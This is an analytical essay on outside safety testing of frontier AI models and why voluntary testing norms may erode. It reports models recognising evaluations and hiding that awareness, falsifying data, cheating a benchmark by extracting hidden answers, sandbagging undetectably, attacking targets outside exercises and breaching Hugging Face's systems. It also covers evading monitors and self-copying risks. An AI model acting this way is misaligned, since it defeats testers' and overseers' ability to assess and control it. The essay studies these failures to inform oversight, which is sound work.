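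Apollo deserves some credit for disclosing that its test produced no conclusion. It would have been easier to report only that it had found nothing alarming, which was true but would have misled readers. Anthropic also deserves some credit for printing the summary, but it released the model without waiting for the experiments that Apollo thought necessary. A scorecard that counts the outside testers named in a system card would include Apollo even though its test was inconclusive.

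More time might not have been enough, because Apollo needed scenarios that the model would believe were real, and nobody knew how to build those reliably. Two more weeks could have produced better tests or another inconclusive result.

### When a model recognises the test

After three working days with Opus 4.6, the British institute concluded that the model had made no attempts to sabotage safety research in its tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of test, in which a model works as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company and the testers look for sabotage attempts.

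The institute also measured whether the model could tell that the company was simulated. Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessors at recognising tests but less likely to mention being in one. When the testers gave each model two conversations and asked which one was a test, Opus 4.6 chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Guessing would give 50%. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for the other two models. A tester who only reads the model's reasoning would get the wrong impression that the tests had become more convincing.

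A model may recognize a test without behaving differently because of it, just as a shopper who notices a camera may never have intended to steal. But the tester can no longer tell whether the model would behave as well if nobody were watching. The institute added that a model might also sabotage research so rarely that a short test would miss it, or wait until it was confident it wouldn't be caught.

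Apollo had the same difficulty with GPT-6 Astra. It had three days to test the model, with fast access and visible reasoning for two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one of its higher reasoning settings and in 50.6% at the highest. Apollo told OpenAI that, given this awareness and the short time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

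Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The British institute put Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises that seemed to give it internet access by accident. The model attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only targets it knew were not real, these results are weaker evidence about how it would treat real ones. But in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them. The institute was still running experiments to settle the question when OpenAI released Astra.

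One way around the problem is to build the test from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own employees had given to AI coding agents, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra continue from there with simulated tools. Astra produced 34 actions that OpenAI's monitoring system classed as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The imitation was fairly good. When another model was asked to pick the real version from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Astra still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks. A developer can run this kind of test because it has records of how its staff use its models, but an outside tester would need the company to share those records.

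METR's GPT-5 test was so useful because METR could read the model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging, but this method may also be getting weaker. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, and that Astra could underperform on purpose without being detected when researchers told it to. OpenAI has not seen the model do this unprompted on a serious scale, and its other tests suggested that Astra behaved better overall than its predecessor. Still, a tester who finds nothing suspicious in the reasoning in 2026 has learned less than METR did in 2025.

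### Cheating, and the price of a hard test

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating spoiled METR's measurement of its time horizon, which is METR's main measure of ability. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

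The result depended on how METR counted those attempts:

- as failures, which is METR's usual practice: about 11 hours;
- left out altogether: 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400;
- as successes: more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure.

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of others and could not fully automate AI research, but it based this mainly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. The conclusion may well have been right, but it relied less on METR's own test than a reader of the headline would assume.

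A different problem with ordinary benchmarks is that models reach the top scores. Claude Opus 4.6 scored close to 100% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, and Anthropic wrote that its existing cybersecurity tests could no longer track its models' progress. A near-perfect score shows that a model has passed a certain level, but not by how much. It may only mean that the developer trained the model on similar questions, as Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, suggested to Axios.

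Harder tests cost more to build, and longer ones cost more to run because they use more computing power. EquiStamp, a testing company, was asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to find serious, unpublished flaws. Its co-founder Chris Canal said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, and bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A few dozen flaws could cost more than a million dollars, which a frontier developer can afford but a small non-profit may not.

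Developers fall back on judgement when benchmarks can no longer rule out a capability. Anthropic had set scores below which it could easily rule out that a model was able to automate an entry-level researcher's job, and Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. Anthropic therefore relied largely on a survey of 16 of its own staff. None thought the model could do the job with the tools then available or expected soon, though some thought it might with much better tools. Their view is useful because they work with the model every day, but they also work for the company that wants to release it. An outside tester with a few days' access has little basis for contradicting them.

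Anthropic disclosed another weakness in its testing of Opus 4.6. Under time pressure, its staff used the model itself to debug the testing software and analyse the results. A misaligned model could have interfered with its own tests. Anthropic thought this unlikely and found no sign of it, but warned that hurried staff might accept code changes they did not fully understand. Outside testers have even less time, so they are presumably also tempted to rely on the model in this way.

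### Danger before the release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, disputes the assumption behind the discussion so far that a model becomes dangerous when it is released. METR argues that this assumption comes from ordinary products. A car maker runs crash tests before it sells a car because the main danger is to the people who will drive it, and a car in the factory harms almost nobody. METR argues that the danger from a powerful AI model begins before release, in three ways.

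A test in the week before launch does nothing about three risks if staff have already been using the model for months. Someone could steal the weights and would then have the model even if the developer deleted its own copy and never released it. Employees could secretly misuse abilities that nobody outside the company knows the model has. The model could also pursue goals of its own during training or while the company uses it for research, for example by sabotaging experiments or copying itself to other computers.

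METR wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, test for dangerous abilities before staff use it widely, and protect the weights from the start. Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens take precautions from the first day, and METR thinks AI developers should do the same. It thinks testing before release is still necessary to stop customers from misusing a model.

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing acted on their own and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo responded on X that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable model with bad aims could already do damage during training or testing inside the company. Some testers now think outsiders should start work while a model is still being trained. OpenAI tightened its controls before it used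 its model Astra widely inside the company. It encrypted the stored copies of Astra, limited the model's use at first, and set up monitoring of its actions during training, testing and everyday work.

One objection to METR's argument is that most of the harm an outsider can currently observe still comes from released models, because far more people use them. A company has at most thousands of staff, compared with hundreds of millions of customers. But METR's argument is about how bad a rare event might be, and an AI system working on its own inside a developer's network can reach things that a customer's chatbot can't, including the code for the next model.

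METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating reassuring because OpenAI's monitoring had caught similar incidents and the company had reported them, which suggested that it would notice something worse. METR would worry more about a future model with no known incidents if training might have taught it to avoid detection. To tell whether such a model was behaving well or hiding its misbehavior, METR would need to see the company's monitoring system, the incidents and how the model was trained. METR wrote that an ordinary test before release cannot provide that access.

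METR has begun to get some of that access. It has tried to evade the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal agents, and has investigated how the agents in the Hugging Face breach behaved. METR says that in October 2026 it also independently assessed how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. The companies still decide whether to give it access.

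## Why would commercial pressure wear away a voluntary norm?

Giving outside testers two more weeks can mean launching two weeks later. The company that waits bears the whole cost of the delay, while much of the benefit goes to people who never buy its products. The company may also lose customers if a rival launches in the meantime. Most explanations of how a testing norm could fail start from this imbalance, but a norm can also wear away without any company deciding to abandon it.

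### The collective-action argument

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), by three researchers at OpenAI, contains the best-known version of the argument. Suppose several companies are building similar systems, and whoever launches first earns the most. If one company cuts its testing, it becomes more likely to finish first, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs. Once they have all done so, they are in roughly the same order as before, but with riskier products.

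This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Such problems can benefit the public, as in a price war, where customers pay less because companies can't agree to keep prices high. But when companies cut safety tests, much of the harm can fall on outsiders, such as the victims of someone who used a model to plan a crime.

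The argument depends on a first-mover advantage, meaning that a company benefits from launching early. An early company can win customers who later find it inconvenient to switch, and can secure scarce chips, data and researchers. But a late company can copy the leader's work, learn what customers want and wait for clearer regulation, and some business scholars think the advantages of launching late often matter more. Askell and colleagues accept that their assumption may be wrong and describe their paper as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios. If a company loses almost nothing by delaying a release for a month, there is little commercial pressure on a testing norm.

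Drug companies also profit from selling early, yet they don't usually compete by cutting back on safety. Askell and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. All three are weaker in AI. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model, just as airline passengers can't inspect the software that flies the plane. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to blame on one company. A large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay, so a company that thinks only about profit has little reason to prevent damage beyond that amount.

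Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Applied to testing, they are:

- **High trust:** each company thinks the others will probably test.
- **Shared upside:** all of them gain a lot if all of them test, perhaps because the public becomes more willing to use AI.
- **Low exposure:** a company that tests while its rivals skip loses little.
- **Low advantage:** a company that skips while its rivals test gains little.
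- **Shared downside:** all of them suffer if all of them skip, for instance because an accident turns the public against the industry.

A company that shows it is keeping its word gives its rivals a reason to keep theirs, but a visible lapse gives them a reason to expect more lapses and prepare for them. Some forgiveness is useful partly because a misunderstanding could otherwise end the cooperation.

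### A game with two companies

A simple game, which is not from their paper and uses invented numbers, shows how quickly these incentives can change. Two companies are each about to release a model, and each can test it properly or skip the tests. The table gives one company's payoff, counting only what the company itself gains:

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | 3 | 1 |
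| **Company skips** | 4 | 2 |

As in Bicchieri's game without a norm, each company does better by skipping tests whatever its rival does, so both skip and get 2 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A penalty for skipping the test can make testing the better choice. Suppose outsiders detect a skipped test with probability *q*, and detection lowers the company's payoff by *s*, through lost customers, resignations or a fine. On average, the company then gets 4 − *qs* if it skips while its rival tests, and 2 − *qs* if both skip. Testing is better whatever its rival does when *qs* is greater than 1. If the penalty is 3, outsiders need to catch just over a third of the lapses.

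If the market then grows and the prize for being the only company to skip rises from 4 to 7, testing remains the better choice against a rival that tests only if 7 − *qs* is less than 3, which means *qs* must be greater than 4. A penalty of 3 is now too small even if detection is certain, because a company that skips and is always caught still gets 4, compared with 3 for testing. The norm fails even though the companies are no less honest and the penalty hasn't changed. Years of compliance while the prize was small would not have revealed this weakness.

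Developers release new models every few months, so a company also has to consider how its rival will respond next time. Without the penalty, each company might test until the other skips, after which both skip for good. With a prize of 4, a company that skips first then gains 1 point now but loses 1 point in every later round, when it gets 2 instead of 3.

Those later losses matter more if the company gives more weight, *w*, to the next round compared with the present one. A loss of 1 point in every later round is worth *w* + *w*² + *w*³ and so on, which adds up to *w*/(1 − *w*). Testing can last if this total is at least the 1 point that skipping gains today, which means *w* must be at least 1/2. With a prize of 7, skipping gains 4 points today, and *w* must be at least 4/5.

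The weight a company gives the next round depends on its patience and on how likely it is to still be competing by then. A company that sees a 30% chance of going bankrupt, or of falling hopelessly behind, before its next release can't give that round a weight above 0.7. That is enough to sustain testing when the prize for skipping it is 4, but not when the prize is 7. Fiercer competition can therefore weaken the norm both by raising the prize and by making the future less certain. Askell and colleagues generally expect cooperation to be easier when companies meet repeatedly, but say very rapid progress would make the race more like a game played once.

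The game also assumes that each company can see whether the other tested. Real cooperation comes in degrees, and agreements are often vague. A company that cuts outside testing from three weeks to three days hasn't clearly skipped testing, so its rivals may not respond at first, and may later decide that three days is normal.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to a rival's lapses in this kind of game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who had played in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

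Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, contrary to the main prediction. Their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. Those who were behind also seemed more willing to take risks, although this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. These patterns are suggestive at most, because the researchers had not predicted them and the players were not running companies.

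### Racing when everyone shares the danger

The two-company game leaves out the possibility that skipping tests causes a disaster for everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this possibility. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1 (here *s* is no longer a penalty). A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

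Three other numbers determine the result:

- *n* is the number of teams;
- *e* is their enmity, which runs from 0, if a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, if a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster;
- *μ* is how much ability varies between teams, compared with what a team gains by dropping every precaution.

Consider a team that doesn't know how able anyone is, including itself. If it gives up a small amount of safety, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has only made a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and if that comes to more than 1, the team takes every precaution. With *μ* set to 1, the chance of disaster is:

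| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 60% |

More rivals make the race more dangerous here, and less hostility makes it safer. In 2018 OpenAI made a promise that might have reduced hostility. It said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Such a promise lowers the danger only if rivals believe it and agree on who counts as safety-conscious.

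The model's most surprising result is that disaster can become more likely when teams know more about their own and each other's abilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2, the chance of disaster is zero if the teams know nothing about anyone's ability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. A leader that can see a rival close behind takes risks to stay ahead. This is awkward for a norm of publishing test results, because rivals can also learn from a system card how capable a model is.

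Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In their model, two firms keep adjusting their speed and can respond to each other. Safety research advances steadily, and when the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The outcome depends on how large that risk is:

- if it is low, both firms race;
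- if it is moderate, they may both race or both hold back, depending on what each expects of the other;
- if it is high, racing is no longer stable, but holding back is.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden abilities make restraint harder because a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so information can tempt them to take risks but can't help them detect cheating. AI developers face each other repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide, and it supports disclosure.

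It also shows that selfish companies might hold back without any law. But the danger restrains them only because it threatens their own profits. A model that helps a poisoner may kill people without putting its developer out of business. Companies that cared only about profit would therefore have more reason to test for a catastrophe that could destroy them than for smaller harms to other people.

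*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that fear of being beaten outweighs the value of waiting even when the possible catastrophe has no limit. The two models differ in how bad it is to lose. Fudenberg and Koh's slower firm still earns something, whereas in *Strategic Preemption* each side fears that its rival will gain complete dominance. A company that expects to survive in second place therefore has more reason to finish its tests.

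A careful company may achieve little alone. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modelled three companies that share the risk of catastrophe while competing for a commercial prize. In the model, if they race, they pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that binds all three stretches the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4%. If only one company slows to that pace, the others slow only partway, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

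Gan's model also suggests that safety work can't fully make up for speed. When every company had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety but could still race, the chance of catastrophe fell only to about 54%. These figures describe a scenario and are not a forecast, since Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from someone else's worked example. Gan also set the strength of competition so that the companies would race, which means the model can't show that competition drives real developers.

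### Do developers want to slow down at all?

In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky argued that developers are not in a prisoner's dilemma because too many people in AI don't want to slow down. He had helped promote safety frameworks and was working at Anthropic by then. Some people in AI don't believe in the risks, he said, and others may accept them for a chance at enormous success. He said Anthropic's competitors would be delighted if it dropped out. Even if everyone who shared his worries left the industry, he expected progress to slow only slightly.

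If he is right, the norm is harder to sustain. If one company in the two-company game would rather both skip testing than both test, the other can't deter it by threatening to skip in return. Building trust wouldn't help either. A law or a large enough penalty might make the first company test, and Karnofsky himself thought that the risk could not become low unless governments made everyone follow the same rules.

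Karnofsky's argument is also convenient for Anthropic, because it implies that a worried company does no harm by racing, and he has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife. More recent events only partly fit his argument. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. If the heads of four leading companies would all prefer to go slower but none will do so alone, they are in the kind of dilemma that Karnofsky denied. But voicing support is easy and doesn't show what any of them would give up.

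Karnofsky was mainly talking about the speed of development. Testing is a much smaller burden on a company, and one that would never agree to a pause might accept a week of tests. He thought developers could get large safety benefits for a very small "tax", and that a company like Anthropic could reduce risk by inventing precautions cheap enough for its rivals to copy.

### When testing pays for itself

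Companies would run some tests even without a norm, because those tests improve the product. A company that finds an embarrassing jailbreak before launch saves itself trouble later. Suppose, in the two-company game, that testing saves a company 1.5 points in complaints and repairs. A company that tests then earns 4.5 against a rival that tests and 2.5 against one that skips, more than it would earn by skipping in either case. The dilemma disappears, at least until the payoff for skipping alone rises to 7.

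This reply works best for the first part of the norm, running the tests, because a developer gets much of the commercial benefit of finding a fault even if it keeps the finding private. If commercial pressure wears the norm away, we should therefore expect developers to keep testing but publish less, give outsiders less access and allow less time for the tests.

Those other parts can still bring rewards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief on safety frameworks (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), notes that a reputation for safety can attract customers, business partners and talented staff, give a company more influence over future regulation, and protect its name after an accident. Askell and colleagues add that many people in companies care about how their work affects others. They treat companies as purely profit-seeking only to examine a bad case, and warn that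 this assumption could become self-fulfilling.

But staff can also favor companies that move fast. Karnofsky hoped that responsible companies would recruit more easily, but he also predicted that if Anthropic slowed down, its rivals would recruit more easily, because some people want to work at the frontier and win. Whether staff strengthen or weaken the norm therefore depends on who they are, and that can change as a company grows.

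Customers and staff also can't punish a company for lapses they don't know about. In the two-company game, their anger is part of the penalty, *s*, while published results and outside tests raise the chance of detection, *q*. A company that stops publishing makes all its other lapses harder to detect. Publishing results and allowing outside tests bring a company less direct benefit than the other parts of the norm, but they help outsiders enforce those parts.

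### Promises with a price for breaking them

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which voluntary promises hold. In the model, two developers race for a prize. Working safely is slower and costs more, while cutting corners risks losing everything. Before they start, each can offer to work safely, and the pledge takes effect only if both agree. A developer that refuses may take risks without punishment, but if one signs and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution can slow it down. Successful strategies then spread, as they might if companies copied whichever rival was doing best.

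At moderate levels of risk, the most successful developers signed the safety pledge, kept it and punished partners that broke it. To avoid being exploited, they worked safely only with others that had signed. When punishing a cheat harmed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers that signed the pledge and then ignored it also survived.

The result is encouraging only for voluntary commitments that carry penalties. The White House and Seoul commitments named their signatories but set no penalty for breaking a promise. Askell and colleagues suggest that a regulator's power to impose sanctions may also explain why self-regulation has worked better in nuclear power than in the chemical industry.

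Han and colleagues also see a benefit in letting developers refuse to sign, because taking risks can be good for society when the danger is small. That conclusion is less convincing for frontier AI, because in their model a disaster wipes out the gains of the developer that took the risk and does not hurt bystanders. If a developer's mistakes could kill strangers, its honest refusal to sign wouldn't protect them.

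### Marginal-risk clauses

A company doesn't have to break its promise if the promise already lets it do less. A marginal-risk clause allows a developer to relax its safeguards when a competitor has released a model with similar risks. "Marginal" here means the extra risk that a model adds to what already exists. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found at least six companies whose safety frameworks measured risk against competitors' models, explicitly or by implication:

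| Company | What its framework said |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | It could lower its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | It might relax its protection against theft if other public models were about as capable and had weaker security |
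| Meta | A model was "critical" only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It considered what a model added to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | It considered what a model added to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses are the clearest. Anthropic added its clause in October 2024, replacing a much narrower exception for an "extreme emergency". It said that if it used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Before relaxing its safeguards, it would have to confirm rigorously what its rival had done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would then announce the change and keep its safeguards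 stronger than the rival's. The clause soon drew criticism (Fortune, 2025). Four of the six companies had revised their frameworks again by September 2026, according to Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), so the table describes the policies at one moment.

There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If terrorists can already get dangerous advice from one model, strict safeguards on another may inconvenience honest users without making anyone much safer. A company may also be more willing to sign a demanding policy if a reckless competitor can't exploit the policy. Karnofsky suggested such an exception in 2023 for this second reason.

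The clause is hard to apply because a company must establish how capable its rival's model is, how good the rival's safeguards are, and whether relaxing its own would leave the overall danger unchanged. Developers struggle to answer the first two questions even about their own models. They also have a commercial reason to overestimate the rival model's capabilities and underestimate its safeguards, because either mistake would help them justify relaxing their own.

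Releasing a dangerous model can add risk even when a rival's model is already just as dangerous. A would-be attacker may not know that the rival's model is dangerous, may find it hard to use, or may get more from the two models together than from either alone. Some harms also grow with the number of users, so bad medical advice from a second popular chatbot can reach people who don't use the first. The chance of an accident grows with each release too. If six companies each release two models, and each model independently has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 11%.

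Each company in that example could truthfully report that neither of its models had added more than 1%. Once a risky model is on the market, it also becomes part of the baseline against which the next company compares its own model. Total risk can therefore keep rising while each increase looks small. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, has warned of "risk creep", and Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" route. They also describe a faster route, in which one careless company leads many others to lower their safeguards at once.

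Other industries usually make the opposite comparison. A principle used in European transport, for example, requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing practice. A marginal-risk clause instead lets a company compare itself with a competitor that has weaker safeguards. It also puts into writing the excuse that nobody else is paying their dues, which Bicchieri used to distinguish social norms from moral ones.

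The excuse that one company's precautions would have made no difference may not work in court. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who develops a fatal disease after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have caused it. Each mine's operator could make this argument, but some courts would hold all five liable. An AI company might be in a particularly weak position if it had identified a risk, guarded against it and then removed the safeguard because of a competitor, since it could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the harm.

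### The normalisation of deviance

A company can also abandon a norm without comparing itself to a rival. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, urged NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would fail in the freezing weather forecast for the launch. Managers overruled them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

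The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger and described a process she called the normalisation of deviance, in which people break a safety rule so often without disaster that the breach starts to look normal. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the O-rings on earlier flights, and each time a shuttle came back safely, the damage looked more acceptable. The launch schedule had also slipped repeatedly. Engineers had once needed to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 those who wanted to delay one had to prove that it was unsafe.

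The managers sincerely believed the launch was safe, so nobody had to be greedy or dishonest. In the two-company game, by contrast, a company knows it is skipping a test and decides the prize is worth it. A larger penalty would deter that company but would do much less to deter people who think they are following the rules.

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI developers are prone to the same drift. They identify four causes:

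- **Pressure to produce:** a test that might delay a launch starts to look like an obstacle.
- **False assurance:** people take the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- **Structural secrecy:** a large organisation divides up its work, so a warning may not reach the person who decides.
- **Weak oversight:** the people who check the work become too close to those who do it, or are the same people.

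False assurance is especially tempting because past success is some evidence of safety, though less than it seems. If every release carried a 5% chance of disaster, a company would have about a 60% chance of getting through ten releases without one. After ten safe releases, most of its staff might regard the eleventh as routine.

Such drift could begin with an inconclusive outside test. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 after Apollo Research had been unable to reach a verdict on it. If nothing terrible follows a release like that, the next manager who faces an inconclusive test has a precedent for going ahead. The precedent would show only that one model caused no visible disaster, but anyone who wants to wait would have to justify the delay. Barkett and colleagues recommend instead that a company should need fresh evidence of safety for each release, and that the people who can stop a launch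 should not report to those responsible for the schedule.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the comparison. The cases are famous disasters, which show how drift happens but not how often it ends badly. An engineer could examine a damaged O-ring, whereas AI researchers often can't tell whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning. AI companies also discuss their own risks far more openly than NASA did, although awareness alone may not stop the drift.

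Published safety frameworks offer a partial check. Zhu compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and found 306 meaningful changes to existing commitments. Three-quarters of them weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. The count excludes 173 new commitments. AI models did much of the coding, and no second person independently checked Zhu's judgements.

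A company may loosen its framework because it has learned which precautions are useless, or because it has got used to working without them. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether revisions come after new findings about safety, which would point to learning, or after competitors' moves, which would point to drift under pressure. Zhu measured the direction of the changes but did not test what had prompted them.

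## Have voluntary safety norms lasted in other fields?

Biologists paused a new kind of experiment in 1974, American chemical companies adopted a safety code after a disaster, and nuclear power companies began inspecting each other's plants. The law requires aircraft makers to test their planes, but their own employees do much of the checking. These four cases differ in who could detect violations and who could punish them. Because all four are famous, they can suggest what helps a norm last but not how often norms last.

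### Biologists pause their own experiments

By the early 1970s, biologists could join DNA from two different organisms, and they called the result recombinant DNA. One early molecule contained the whole genome of a monkey virus, and some researchers feared that bacteria carrying such genes might escape and make people ill. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg gathered seven scientists at MIT to discuss the hazards. In an open letter published in *Science* that July, they asked researchers to stop such work until an international conference had assessed the danger.

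Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this can only mean that no violations are known.

The pause was probably easy to keep because it was temporary and because the people who asked for it worked in the field and were giving up experiments of their own. Academics also get credit for an experiment only by publishing it, so a scientist who broke the pause would have gained very little without revealing the breach. An AI company, by contrast, can make money from a model without telling anyone how it tested the model.

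About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 and agreed on how to resume recombinant DNA research. The meeting led to guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1976, as the Embryo Project Encyclopedia describes. The NIH was the main American funder of medical research, so scientists who ignored the guidelines risked losing grants. Voluntary restraint had to work without that penalty for only about two years, and the full pause lasted about seven months.

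From the late 1970s the NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages, as experiments and experience failed to reveal the dangers people had feared. Biologists had wanted this and supplied much of the evidence for it, which is some reason for suspicion. But the NIH, which made the decision, was not competing with anyone to finish an experiment.

### Chemical companies adopt a code

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of six codes that every member had to adopt.

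The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

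To test whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used the government's public records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry. Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to join. After joining, members improved more slowly than companies that stayed out.

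That second finding is less secure than the first. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, membership no longer had a statistically significant effect. But that estimate relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study gives good reason to doubt that the programme sped up its members' progress, but only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

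Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account for the fact that companies choose whether to join. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001, and looked for factors that would push a company to join without directly changing pollution at a given plant. For instance, local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might make the whole company more likely to join without directly reducing pollution at its plant in Louisiana. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this increase would offset roughly four years of progress.

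The size of the effect depends on the method. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the work, used a smaller sample. It found a 7–9% increase in air pollution per employee in some comparisons, and no reduction on average in any of them. Members did not cut pollution faster than everyone else in any of the studies.

Two estimates suggest, however, that membership reduces accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by 69.3%, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

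The same programme seems to have worked against explosions but not against steady pollution, perhaps because an explosion kills a company's own workers and wrecks its own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If so, this fits the prediction that AI developers will keep running the tests that protect their own products and neglect the parts of the norm that mainly benefit outsiders.

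The association later required every member to have outside certification by 2005. According to Quality Digest, the reasons included calls for independent oversight and the fact that regulations had come to require most of what the programme did. In 1988, 87% of the programme went beyond what regulations required, but by 2002 only 25% did.

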